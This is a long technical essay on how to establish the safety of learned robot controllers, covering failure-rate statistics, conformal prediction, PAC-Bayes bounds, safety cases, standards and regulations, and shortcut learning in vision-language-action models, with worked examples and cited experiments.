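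But the proof covers only the last step. It can show that the robot keeps the pan a metre from the child, provided the monitor has recognised the child and detected that the pan is hot. The monitor is likely to be another large network, and Kim's group concedes that it may share training data with the controller it is checking, and so make the same mistakes. It may also be slow, so the action gate has to impose cautious limits while it waits. The paper reports no experiments measuring how often such monitors would miss a danger. Its examples show that each single layer misses something, but not that the combination would catch it, so they support a weaker claim than the word "necessary" in its title.

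## The case for statistical evidence and safety cases

Some engineers think we should trust a robot in an open environment on the basis of measured failure rates, engineering argument and continued monitoring. Nobody can prove that a monitor will recognise every child and every hot pan, but engineers can count how often it fails. A proof about a kitchen or a street would need a model and a specification that nobody knows how to write. People also accept many other machines without a proof of safety. Nobody has proved that a jet engine won't fail in flight, but manufacturers test engines, airlines log faults, and a twin-engine airliner can land on one engine.

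Developers who take this view can treat the camera, the network and the surroundings as a single black box, so they need neither an equation for the camera nor a causal graph. They collect the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. But this approach requires many trials and assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the trials.

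### How much a clean record shows

If a robot fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15% |
| 300 | 1% |
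| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The first row gives the record of the physical FEARL robot with its shield. The last row gives what a developer needs to show 99.999% reliability, which at two minutes per run is about 14 months of continuous operation without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 runs.

A small test can still reveal a serious problem. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a robot received 15 hazardous tasks involving vitamins, a cat or a knife, and refused none of them. By the formula, its true refusal rate is at most about 20%, which is low enough to justify action. The robot completed the harmful task in four of the 15 trials, which is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The other 11 attempts failed because the arm was clumsy, so a more capable robot would probably do more harm.

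Repeated runs in the same place are not independent evidence about other places. If a robot completes 1,000 clean runs in each of ten kitchens, those 10,000 runs count as only ten trials for estimating how many kitchens contain something that makes the robot fail. At 95% confidence, up to 26% of kitchens could still be dangerous.

Developers also have to measure whether the robot meets safety requirements, as well as whether it completes the task. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four robot policies on tasks with safety requirements that applied before, during or after the robot moved an object. In 23.9% of all runs, the robot completed the task but broke the safety requirement. A benchmark that recorded only task success would have counted these runs as successes.

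Road deaths are so rare that a self-driving fleet must drive a very long way to demonstrate a low death rate. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars.

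Commercial fleets have since made larger samples possible. In 2025, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January of that year. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The sample is about a fifth of 275 million miles, so it provides little evidence about deaths, but serious injuries are common enough to measure. However, Waymo had to put the cars on the road to get this evidence, which covers only the cities and software versions in the data.

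### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. In its system, KnowNo, the language model proposes several next steps and rates its confidence in each. If the conformal set contains only one step, the robot takes it; otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

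To calibrate the system, the developers collect N example situations and label the correct step in each. Each example gets a score:

score = 1 − (confidence in the correct step)

They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as a threshold q, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up and ε is the error rate they will accept. In a new situation, the set contains every step with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

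The guarantee holds because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. The chance that its score is no larger than the k-th smallest is therefore at least 1 − ε. This is true even if the language model's confidence is inaccurate, though a poor model will produce large sets and make the robot ask for help often.

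KnowNo uses 400 calibration examples. For ε = 15%, k is 341. If the 341st smallest score is 0.8, the set contains every step with a confidence of at least 0.2. Suppose a user asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.4 to the metal one. Both are in the set, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. This rule achieves 85% on average over possible calibration sets. To be 99% confident that one particular set of 400 examples achieves 85%, a developer has to aim for about 89%.

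In the experiments, KnowNo reached the chosen success levels with 10% to 24% less human help than the comparison methods. But the guarantee covers only the choice of step. It assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. It also treats all errors alike, so the permitted 15% could include the error with the metal bowl.

Planning over several steps creates a further problem because each action affects what the robot sees next, so the situations are no longer independent. KnowNo solves this by calibrating on whole sequences and scoring each one by the step where the model was least confident of the right answer.

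Other researchers use conformal prediction to set the threshold of a failure alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) both calibrate their alarms on successful runs only. The resulting guarantee limits how often the alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded, but it does not limit missed failures, so even an alarm that never went off would satisfy it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also detects failures without examples of them, by checking whether the robot's successive plans are consistent and whether the task is progressing. Such monitors may work well, but only tests that include failures can show how many they miss.

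### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory bounds how badly a trained controller will do in new environments, using its results in the training environments. It applies to a controller that makes a random choice before each run, such as which of many learned ways of grasping to use. Training starts with a distribution P₀ over these choices, which developers must fix before they see the training environments, and turns it into a better distribution P. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, obtain P₀ by behavioural cloning and then improve it in N simulated environments. With probability at least 1 − δ,

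expected cost ≤ training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

For a task that either succeeds or fails, the cost is the failure rate. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much P differs from P₀. A controller that needed large changes to succeed in the training environments may have adapted to their peculiarities, so its penalty is larger. Even if training leaves P equal to P₀, the penalty at δ = 1% is about 9 percentage points for 500 environments and about 1 point for 50,000. The researchers calculate their final figures with a tighter version of the formula.

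| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Success in new simulated environments | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 74 of 75 |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39 of 45 |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 36 of 45 |
| Driving around furniture | 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.9% | Not tested |

In the easy pushing task, two of the three sets of 15 real trials had success rates below the guaranteed 88.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics. Chance could also explain the shortfall, since a robot with a true success rate of 88.8% would succeed in 12 or fewer of 15 trials nearly a quarter of the time. In any case, the theorem doesn't cover the real arm, because it applies to environments from the same distribution as the training environments, which were all simulated.

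The bounds are also weaker than those from ordinary testing. The mug controller succeeded in 492 of 500 new simulated environments, which gives a lower bound of about 96.5% on its success rate with 99% confidence, compared with 93.0% from PAC-Bayes. But PAC-Bayes doesn't require developers to set aside any environments for testing, and it lets them train the controller to improve the bound. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) further reduces the need for real data by using generative models to construct P₀.

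### Policies that decline to run

A robot can improve its record by not acting when it is likely to fail. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, includes a prompt with instructions to decline if the requested object isn't visible, if the instruction could refer to several things, or if the action is impossible or creates an avoidable risk.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) don't reliably hold still when they have no valid instruction. All six trained models in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) moved by default in this situation. The paper argues that a safety case for a robot that takes spoken or written commands has to specify what the robot does when it has no valid instruction, and that it should hold still. Training a model on examples of inaction helped only superficially, because the model learned to react to the wording of empty instructions.

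Declining is more useful if the robot can identify what kind of help it needs. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a vision-language model to assess the movements a controller proposes, and conformal prediction to calibrate the model's assessments. The robot can then act, ask the user what they meant, or request more training. The last option matters because a clearer instruction won't help a robot that can't perform the movement.

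*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) instead restricts where a controller may run. The method renders what a camera on the robot's hand would see from many positions near the demonstrations. A position belongs to the permitted region if the goal is in view and the controller's own image encoder produces features similar to those from the demonstrations. When the robot is about to leave the region, a recovery controller makes the smallest correction that keeps it inside. On a real arm that sorted candy, the method raised one controller's success rate from 62% to 86%. With an unfamiliar starting position, a push during the run and new objects in the scene, success rose from 42% to 84%.

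Ahmed and colleagues call this an "execution guarantee", but they define it as reaching the controller's best attainable success rate, which doesn't measure harm. They estimated that rate from runs without the recovery controller, and the robot then exceeded the estimate, so it can't have been the maximum. The method also doesn't account for whether a grasp is feasible, and it needs a separate region for each goal. Their results show convincingly that keeping a robot in familiar views makes it more reliable, but not that it makes the robot safe.

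### Testing inside a learned simulator

Developers can rarely afford 300,000 physical runs, so they would like to do most of them in a learned simulator, a world model that generates the next image from the current image and the controller's action. The controller responds to the generated image, and the loop continues without a physical robot. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, cites work on these closed-loop video simulators and on statistical methods for using imperfect ones.

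A learned simulator can be wrong in ways that favour the controller. For example, it may show a fast grip on a wine glass succeeding if the operators in its training data, like those of the remote-controlled arm, used fast movements mostly on sturdy objects.

Developers can correct for an imperfect simulator by repeating some runs on the real robot. Suppose a controller succeeds in 96% of 10,000 simulated runs. Developers then run the real robot in 100 of the simulated scenes, and it succeeds in 88, while the simulator predicted success in 94. Subtracting this 6-point difference from 96% gives an estimated real success rate of 90%. If the simulator and the robot disagreed in eight of the 100 scenes, the margin of error is about 5.4 points. The 100 real runs alone would have given a margin of 6.4 points, so adding the 10,000 simulated runs reduced it only as much as about 38 more real runs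 would have.

The benefit grows as the simulator gets more accurate, but developers have to establish that accuracy with real runs. If the simulator and the robot agreed in all 100 scenes, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 3% of scenes. Therefore, no number of simulated runs alone can establish 99.999% reliability. Simulated runs are probably most useful for finding failures, which developers can then reproduce on the real robot.

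### When the setting or the policy changes

These bounds all describe the process that generated the test data. That process includes the building, the lighting, the people and the controller. Moving the robot to a new site or retraining it intervenes on that process, so the old bound may no longer hold.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) concerns optimisation software, but one of its theorems applies generally and shows how much a shift of known size weakens a guarantee. A method that guarantees 1 − α under the old distribution guarantees 1 − α − ρ under the new one, where ρ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose that 2% of the scenes in a new building are of a kind that never occurred in the tests, and the rest are as before. Then ρ is 2%, and a guarantee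 of 95% falls to 93%, which may be acceptable. A guarantee of 99.999%, established by 300,000 clean runs, falls to 97.999%, which allows about 2,000 times as many failures.

In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) account for distribution shift during training. Their simulated vehicle learned to avoid cylinders in 5,000 environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 93.0% in similar ones. They then required the guarantee to hold for every distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the training distribution. This range was just wide enough to include a test setting whose cylinders were on average 11 centimetres larger in radius. The guarantee fell to 80.3%, although actual success in that setting was about 91.8%. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate the divergence because they had designed both sets of cylinders, but nobody can calculate it for two cities.

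Reweighting the old data gives a less pessimistic answer if developers know what has changed. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 1% of runs by day and 10% at night, and 90% of its test runs took place by day. Its overall failure rate is 1.9%. In a new city where half of its runs will be at night, the prediction is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

This is the same correction as for the remote-controlled arm, with time of day in place of fragility. It also depends on the causal assumption that the move may change how often the robot drives at night, but not how often it fails when it does. If the new city has fewer street lamps, the assumption is false, and developers can't detect this from the old data. With camera images, they would also have to estimate how much more common each kind of image is in the new setting. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such weights are hard to calculate,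 which has limited the practical use of these methods. Other conformal methods adjust their thresholds after errors occur, which is of limited use if the first error injures somebody.

A new version of the controller causes a shift even if the robot keeps working in the same place. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next, because the new policy produces different trajectories. It assumes a limit on how much the score can rise from any starting state when the policy changes, and adds that amount to the threshold. If a safety filter allows for position errors of 10 centimetres and an update can increase them by at most 3, the filter must then allow for 13. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar correction for groups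 of robots, where changing the safety margins changes how the robots move. Such a limit may be available for a small adjustment to a known control law, but nobody has a comparable one for a retrained VLA, so its developers have to test again.

### Safety cases

A safety case breaks a claim like "this robot is safe enough for hospital corridors" into smaller claims and supports each with suitable evidence. Developers may prove properties of the braking logic, measure the force of the motors in a laboratory, and run trials of the network's behaviour around people. They must also document the assumptions that connect the pieces of the argument and how the operator will notice if one stops being true.

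Testing components separately and combining the evidence can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the network proposes no dangerous movements in 300 trials, and a separate monitor catches all 3,000 dangerous movements it is tested on. With 95% confidence in each limit, the network proposes a dangerous movement in at most 1% of runs, and the monitor misses at most 0.1% of dangerous movements. If the two fail independently, a dangerous movement gets through in at most one run in 100,000. Showing this takes 3,300 trials instead of 300,000, although the confidence that both limits hold is about 90% rather than 95%.

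Multiplying the failure rates of the network and the monitor gives the wrong combined rate if they have a common cause of failure. Glare on a shared camera, for example, could hide a child from both. In the worst case, the monitor misses exactly the scenes the network gets wrong, and the combined rate could be one in 1,000. The glare is a confounder, and testing each part separately won't reveal its effect. Engineers can give the monitor a different kind of sensor, or deliberately create glare and observe both parts at once. A safety case requires a causal model of how the robot's protections can fail together, though not of everything the robot does.

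Reichwein (2026), in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, objects to relying on success rates at all. He would approve a picking robot that succeeds 97% of the time and never crushes a hand, but not one that succeeds 99.9% of the time and occasionally does something irreversible. He has a commercial interest because he runs a company that works on this problem, but the distinction is sound, and the *SafeStage* results support it. However, the claim that a robot never crushes a hand also needs evidence. A force limit in the motors is good evidence because it is simple enough to test thoroughly, but it doesn't prevent harms that involve little force, such as the robot handing a child a hot pan.

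Reichwein's stronger point is that a safety case applies only to one physical configuration. According to him, Google DeepMind has run a single trained version of Gemini Robotics 2 on a humanoid with two different types of hand and on a fixed pair of arms. Developers can transfer the network to a new hand in hours, but the earlier safety case and its evidence no longer apply, because the new hand changes the possible forces and the places where fingers can get trapped.

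### What standards and regulations ask for

Under ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, safety depends on the application. Its 2025 revision was the first major one in 14 years. Reichwein reports that the revision incorporates earlier limits on force, speed and distance from people, and drops the term "collaborative robot" because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on the whole installation. The standard assumes that the robot stays upright without active balancing. A separate standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, was still a working draft in July 2026.

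UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, makes the safety case the central requirement for autonomous vehicles. It requires developers to argue that the whole system is safe, including any parts that use machine learning, and to keep checking the argument against data from vehicles in use. It doesn't prescribe a mileage or a design. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires manufacturers to set safety requirements for AI components, show that their data suit those requirements, and build an assurance argument from the results. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and treats as more provisional. Neither document requires a mathematical proof about a neural network.

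The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and binding from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components and machinery that rely on machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform safety functions. It is debatable whether this covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The condition about safety functions may matter more, because a manufacturer whose VLA only proposes movements, while a conventional shield keeps people safe, has a good argument that the requirement doesn't apply to the VLA. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep the guarantee outside the network.

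## Whether current robot policies act on causes

Explicit causal models are much less useful if large controllers already respond to the right causes, and developers could then focus on shields and testing instead. But if the controllers respond to something that merely accompanied the right action in training, they will fail when that correlation no longer holds, like the car that relied on its brake light. Researchers who study VLAs usually call this failure shortcut learning. A shortcut is a nuisance variable that the controller uses in place of the cause.

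### Changing one factor at a time

Watching a controller succeed doesn't show what it responds to. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with two simulated agents that had learned to find a reward pill at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the floor was sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. The researchers watched both agents in mazes like agent A's, then switched the pill's position at random without changing the floor.

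| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left, in mazes like those in A's training | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes left when the researchers set the pill's position to the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |

Agent A was following the floor. After the intervention, the floor no longer matched the pill's location in half of the mazes, so the agent found the pill only about half the time. Longer observation in the original mazes would not have revealed this, because following the floor and following the pill lead to the same action there. Déletang and colleagues add that it can be much harder to identify the feature an agent relies on than to discover that it relies on the wrong one. Moving the pill reveals the fault, but researchers have to suspect the floor before they can test it.

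The same test works on a robot. An experimenter changes one factor, such as the background, the camera position or the wording of the instruction, holds everything else fixed, and compares the robot's actions. Some changes, such as adding an object away from the robot's path, should not affect the actions, while others, such as naming a different object in the instruction, should. A good test needs both kinds, because a controller that ignores its camera would pass a test that only added irrelevant objects.

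Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbot*, turn this into a score. Let R be how much the action changes when it shouldn't, relative to the size of the correct action. Let S be the fraction of the required change that the controller makes when its action should change. With both limited to between 0 and 1,

score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + (1 − R))

A controller that ignores its input has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores 0. A controller that is never distracted but makes only a fifth of each required change scores 0.33. The researchers determine the required change by recording an expert twice from the same starting state, once under the original condition and once under the edited one. They then only need to feed the original and edited inputs to the network, without running the robot.

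In tests of 36 trained networks on a real arm, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with good performance in trials designed to expose shortcuts. The correlation for ordinary task success was 0.31. The group that ran the tests also designed the score, the trials and some of the training methods, so an independent check would be valuable. But the low correlation for task success fits what happened in the maze.

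### Failures in current controllers

Liu and colleagues further trained π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on 500 demonstrations of putting a named object into a named container. When they placed a distracting object near the camera on the robot's wrist, the robot reached for it in 68% of 50 trials. In another 50 trials, they made the gripper close on nothing, and the robot lifted the empty gripper anyway in 82% of them. In the demonstrations, a lift had always followed a closed gripper, so the network could learn to reproduce them without detecting whether the gripper held anything.

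Removing the wrist camera reduced the distraction rate to 12%, so this robot would have ranked first in a test that only added distractors. Without the camera, however, it selected the instructed object in only 48% of trials, down from 88%, and its success on the ordinary task fell from 42% to 26%.

Camera position can also override the instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on two sets of real-arm demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they combined the first camera position with the second instruction, the robot did the first task. It succeeded 20% of the time across the two swapped combinations. Liu and colleagues cite several other studies from 2025 and 2026, including one by Fang and colleagues, in which VLAs underuse language or vision overrides it.

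In both experiments, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network on demonstrations of a narrow range of tasks. Xing and colleagues deliberately tied each instruction to one camera position, whereas Liu and colleagues used ordinary successful demonstrations, which contain unplanned misleading regularities. The results suggest that large-scale pretraining doesn't protect a controller from learning a shortcut later, which matters because developers often fine-tune VLAs for particular jobs. They are weaker evidence about what pretraining itself teaches, but Xing and colleagues give one example. They told three controllers trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings, to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection. None of these studies tested the largest commercial controllers,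 such as Gemini Robotics 2.

The benchmark LIBERO-Plus covers more factors. It takes the household tasks of LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, and changes the camera viewpoint, sensor noise, lighting, background, object layout, starting position of the robot, or instruction, without changing the task. *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut* (Lin, Shailesh and colleagues, 2026) tested four controllers on all 10,030 variations. The controllers were trained only on the original LIBERO demonstrations. Two of them, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, are VLAs. The other two, FAST-WAM and ImageWAM, build on models that learn to predict future images.

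| Success rate | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus average | New viewpoint | New background | Changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 58.3% | 85.3% | 52.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 93.5% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 89.8% | 75.7% |
| FAST-WAM | 97.6% | 51.4% | 16.4% | 53.7% | 68.9% |
| ImageWAM | 98.1% | 83.0% | 82.2% | 88.3% | 91.0% |

FAST-WAM did much better than π0.5 on the original tasks but much worse on the variations, so success on the original tasks was again a poor predictor of success on the variations. The models also have different weaknesses. MolmoAct2's performance hardly changes with a new background, but it fails most of the time from a new viewpoint. These figures may understate what the architectures can do, because Lin and colleagues trained the action-generating parts from scratch instead of starting from published robot controllers.

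However, a drop in success doesn't prove that a controller used a shortcut. A new viewpoint changes where everything appears in the image, so a robot can aim for the right object and miss. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the crossed-camera experiment in simulation on several VLAs and recorded which task the robot attempted, to separate the two kinds of failure. The small model SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of crossed trials but never attempted the wrong task. π0 succeeded in none and attempted the wrong task in 99%.

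All these VLAs had the same training data, so the data alone don't determine whether a shortcut develops. Larger models didn't avoid the shortcut either. π0 and π0.5 are far larger than SmolVLA, and they almost always followed the camera position. When Gerigk and colleagues gave SmolVLA a different pretrained vision-language model as its base, it generally became more prone to shortcuts, even when the new base scored higher on general benchmarks. These results make it less likely that better and larger pretrained models will remove the problem by themselves.

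### How data create shortcuts

Open X-Embodiment combines recordings that many groups made separately. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found little variety within each and little visual overlap between them. A network trained on this data can therefore use a camera image to identify the sub-dataset and narrow down the likely tasks without reading the instruction.

They measure the strength of this link with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if task and viewpoint are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, it is

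4 / (C + 4)

C is the sum, in bits, of the task entropy and the viewpoint entropy within each of the two sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four tasks and four viewpoints, in all combinations, all four entropies are 2 bits, so C is 8 and the measure falls to one third.

The formula assumes that task and viewpoint vary independently within each sub-dataset. If they don't, more variety can hurt performance. Suppose a developer films five tasks from one viewpoint and five from another, which gives a measure of 0.46. If the developer instead films each of the ten tasks from its own viewpoint, the measure rises to 1. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten in this way, the success of a small VLA called MiniVLA on crossed combinations dropped to zero.

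A small amount of the right data can help a lot. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third task, filmed from both camera positions, to their real-robot experiment. Success on the crossed combinations of the original two tasks rose from 20% to 75%, and the camera position no longer caused the robot to do the wrong task. Using an image generator to show each original demonstration from the other camera position raised success from 20% to 55%.

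The third task is especially interesting because the new demonstrations didn't rule out the shortcut. A network could have fitted all the data by doing the third task when told to and otherwise going by the camera position. The trained network followed the instruction instead. This gives some support to the view that varied training will teach the right rule without covering every combination, although the evidence comes from one robot and three simple tasks.

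More demonstrations of the same kind help much less. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of ordinary demonstrations used to train π0.5 from 125 to 1,000, success rose from 30% to 48%, but the robot's shortcuts remained almost as common. The rate of reaching for the distractor fell only from 74% to 66%, and the rate of lifting an empty gripper from 86% to 80%. One would expect this from the theorems linking competence to causal models, since the extra demonstrations contain almost no new causal information.

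### Removing the demonstrations that teach the shortcut

Developers can also remove data. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy to take a book from a shelf. The robot should pull the book out horizontally if nothing lies on top of it, and vertically if another book does. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but each movement occurred more often with a particular background colour. The tests always used a white background, which had been more common with horizontal pulls. The robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, making that book fall, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 runs.

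CUPID estimates how much each demonstration contributed to such failures. The researchers run the trained robot 25 times and give each run a result of R = 1 for success or R = −1 for failure. For every action in a run, they estimate how much more likely the network would have been to choose it if a given demonstration had counted slightly more in training. The demonstration's score is

score = average over runs of (R / H) × (sum of its influences on the actions in the run)

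where H is the length of the run. A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely gets a low score. This estimate uses the network's gradients, so nobody has to retrain it once for each demonstration.

The lowest-scoring demonstrations were mostly horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Retrained without the low-scoring demonstrations, the network succeeded in 84% of runs. Another method, which learns to distinguish states in successful runs from those in failed runs, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead. The book was present when the robot failed, but the white background caused the wrong movement.

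CUPID found the problem without any prior information that the background mattered, but the developers had to test the robot where the background and the stacked book called for different movements. If every white-background test had used a book with nothing on top, CUPID would have had no such failures to trace. The retrained robot was also tested only against white backgrounds, so the 84% doesn't show how it would behave in front of the other colour.

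### Making the image a less convenient guide

Gerigk and colleagues reduce shortcuts by changing the training method. Their method, task scrubbing, trains an adversary to identify the task from the image features alone. Wen and colleagues also used an adversary, but against copying. Task scrubbing therefore targets any visual cue to the task, such as the camera position, the background or the colour of a cup.

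With π0, scrubbing reduced attempts at the wrong task in crossed trials from 99% to 0% and raised success from 0% to 48%. Success on the original combinations stayed at about 70%. With π0.5, it worked in only two of three training runs. In the third, the robot still followed the camera position about 90% of the time, and average success on the original combinations fell from 66% to 45%. On a real two-armed robot, a variant of SmolVLA that had always followed the cup's colour and the background succeeded in all 40 crossed trials after scrubbing.

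After training, a separate classifier could still identify the task from the image features, so scrubbing had not erased the cue. Gerigk and colleagues explain that the instruction is a steadier guide to the task because the features keep changing during training. Finding a nuisance variable inside a network therefore does not by itself show that the variable controls the robot. Training π0 with a penalty on attention to images, to make it attend more to the instruction, still left 68% of crossed trials on the wrong task.

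Task scrubbing depends on the developer's causal assumption that the instruction, not the scene, should determine the task. This assumption suits "put the cup on the left" but fits "tidy the kitchen" less well, because what the robot should do next depends on what it sees. Gerigk and colleagues tested only pairs of tasks, and they chose the strength of the scrubbing by looking at success in crossed trials. A developer who doesn't know which factors to cross couldn't choose the strength this way.

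### Whether a repair helps with factors nobody varied

Nobody can vary everything a robot might encounter, so the case for broad training depends on whether training on some changes helps with others. Perturbot tests this with three additions to the training data. The first edits distracting objects into the wrist-camera images, away from the robot's path. The second provides captions that describe the robot's exact action and its target object. The third adds random and failed movements, each labelled with what the robot actually did.

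| Added to training | Vision score | Language score | Movement score | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 42% |
| Distracting objects | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 52% |
| Detailed captions | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 54% |
| Random and failed movements | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 56% |
| All three | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 84% |
| Twice as many ordinary demonstrations | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 48% |

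Each addition helped with the shortcut it targeted but barely affected the other two. Together, the additions doubled the success rate and cut distraction from 68% to 20% and empty lifts from 82% to 24%, but the scores are still far from 1.

Liu and colleagues also trained on tidy simulated scenes and tested on scenes with random clutter, textures, lighting and table heights. Their method raised success in the test scenes from 46.0% to 58.2%, but only to 49.8% without the distracting objects it adds to training. Most of the gain therefore depended on those objects, which target clutter, one of the factors varied in the test.

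Training on generated images has given a more encouraging result. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a video generator to give real demonstrations new backgrounds and lighting. On a task of picking up a toy, π0's success rate in front of new backgrounds rose from 5% to 85%. With new distracting objects on the table, it rose from 30% to 65%, but it rose almost as much in the original setting, from 40% to 70%. This suggests that the controller improved generally rather than learning to ignore distractions.

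A diffusion policy in the same study is a better example of carry-over. It succeeded in 55% of 20 trials in the original setting but in none with distracting objects. After training on the generated videos, it succeeded in 70% of trials in each setting. Unless the generated backgrounds happened to contain new objects, varying the background helped the policy handle distracting objects.

Tong and colleagues warn that too much generated data can do harm. The error in predicted actions on unfamiliar scenes was 0.0700 with real data alone and 0.0010 with equal amounts of real and generated data. It rose to 0.0242 with three times as much generated as real data, but fell to 0.0015 with four times as much. The higher error at three times may therefore reflect one unstable training run rather than a general limit on how much generated data is useful.

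Lin and colleagues provide the most direct test of carry-over, because their method involves no training on the LIBERO-Plus changes. Latent interface training has two stages. In the first, the part of the network that generates movements learns without any images. It receives the instruction, the robot's state and the position the gripper should reach at the end of the movement. In the second stage, images become available, but only through 100 learned vectors, which also have to encode that final gripper position:

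L = L(action) + 0.3 · L(position)

The aim is for the image to determine where the robot goes and for the background to have little effect on how it moves.

Average success on LIBERO-Plus rose by 10.7 percentage points for π0.5, 8.3 for MolmoAct2, 9.2 for FAST-WAM and 3.9 for ImageWAM. Success rose in 26 of the 28 combinations of controller and changed factor. For MolmoAct2, success on the original LIBERO tasks rose by only 0.6 points, so most of its gain came from greater robustness. About half of this gain disappeared when the movement-generating part could also access the image features directly. The improved MolmoAct2 still failed in more than half of the trials with new viewpoints, and it did slightly worse than before with changed instructions.

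The evidence for greater robustness is weaker on a real arm. Across three tasks, the success rate with MolmoAct2 rose from 74.7% to 88.0% in the familiar setting and from 50.0% to 63.3% with distracting objects. The distracting objects lowered success by about 25 points both before and after this improvement. The losses from new lighting and from a missing camera each shrank by about three points, which is too little to interpret with 30 runs per condition.

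Repairs that target one shortcut mostly leave the others in place, but some general changes to training help with visual factors that nobody varied. None of these results shows that gains under visual changes carry over to physical changes, such as a heavier object or a slippery surface.

### Choosing the right object and choosing the right movement

Some researchers argue that success rates can't show whether VLAs understand physical action. A VLA has to identify the object an instruction refers to and choose a movement that will work on it. Pretraining on text and images from the internet plausibly helps with identifying the object. That help alone could explain success on a new task if the new object is similar enough to a familiar one for a familiar movement to work. On this view, researchers have treated rising benchmark scores as evidence of physical understanding without testing for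 it separately, and later papers have repeated this interpretation with growing confidence.

Two robots can have the same overall success rate even if only one can handle objects much heavier than any in training. In a hypothetical test, each robot picks up 80 of 100 new objects, 20 of which are that heavy. The first picks up every object of familiar weight and drops every heavy one, while the second picks up 80% of each kind.

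Perturbot's starting controller shows that a policy can identify the right object without responding to whether its grasp has worked. The controller selected the instructed object in 88% of trials but lifted an empty gripper in 82%.

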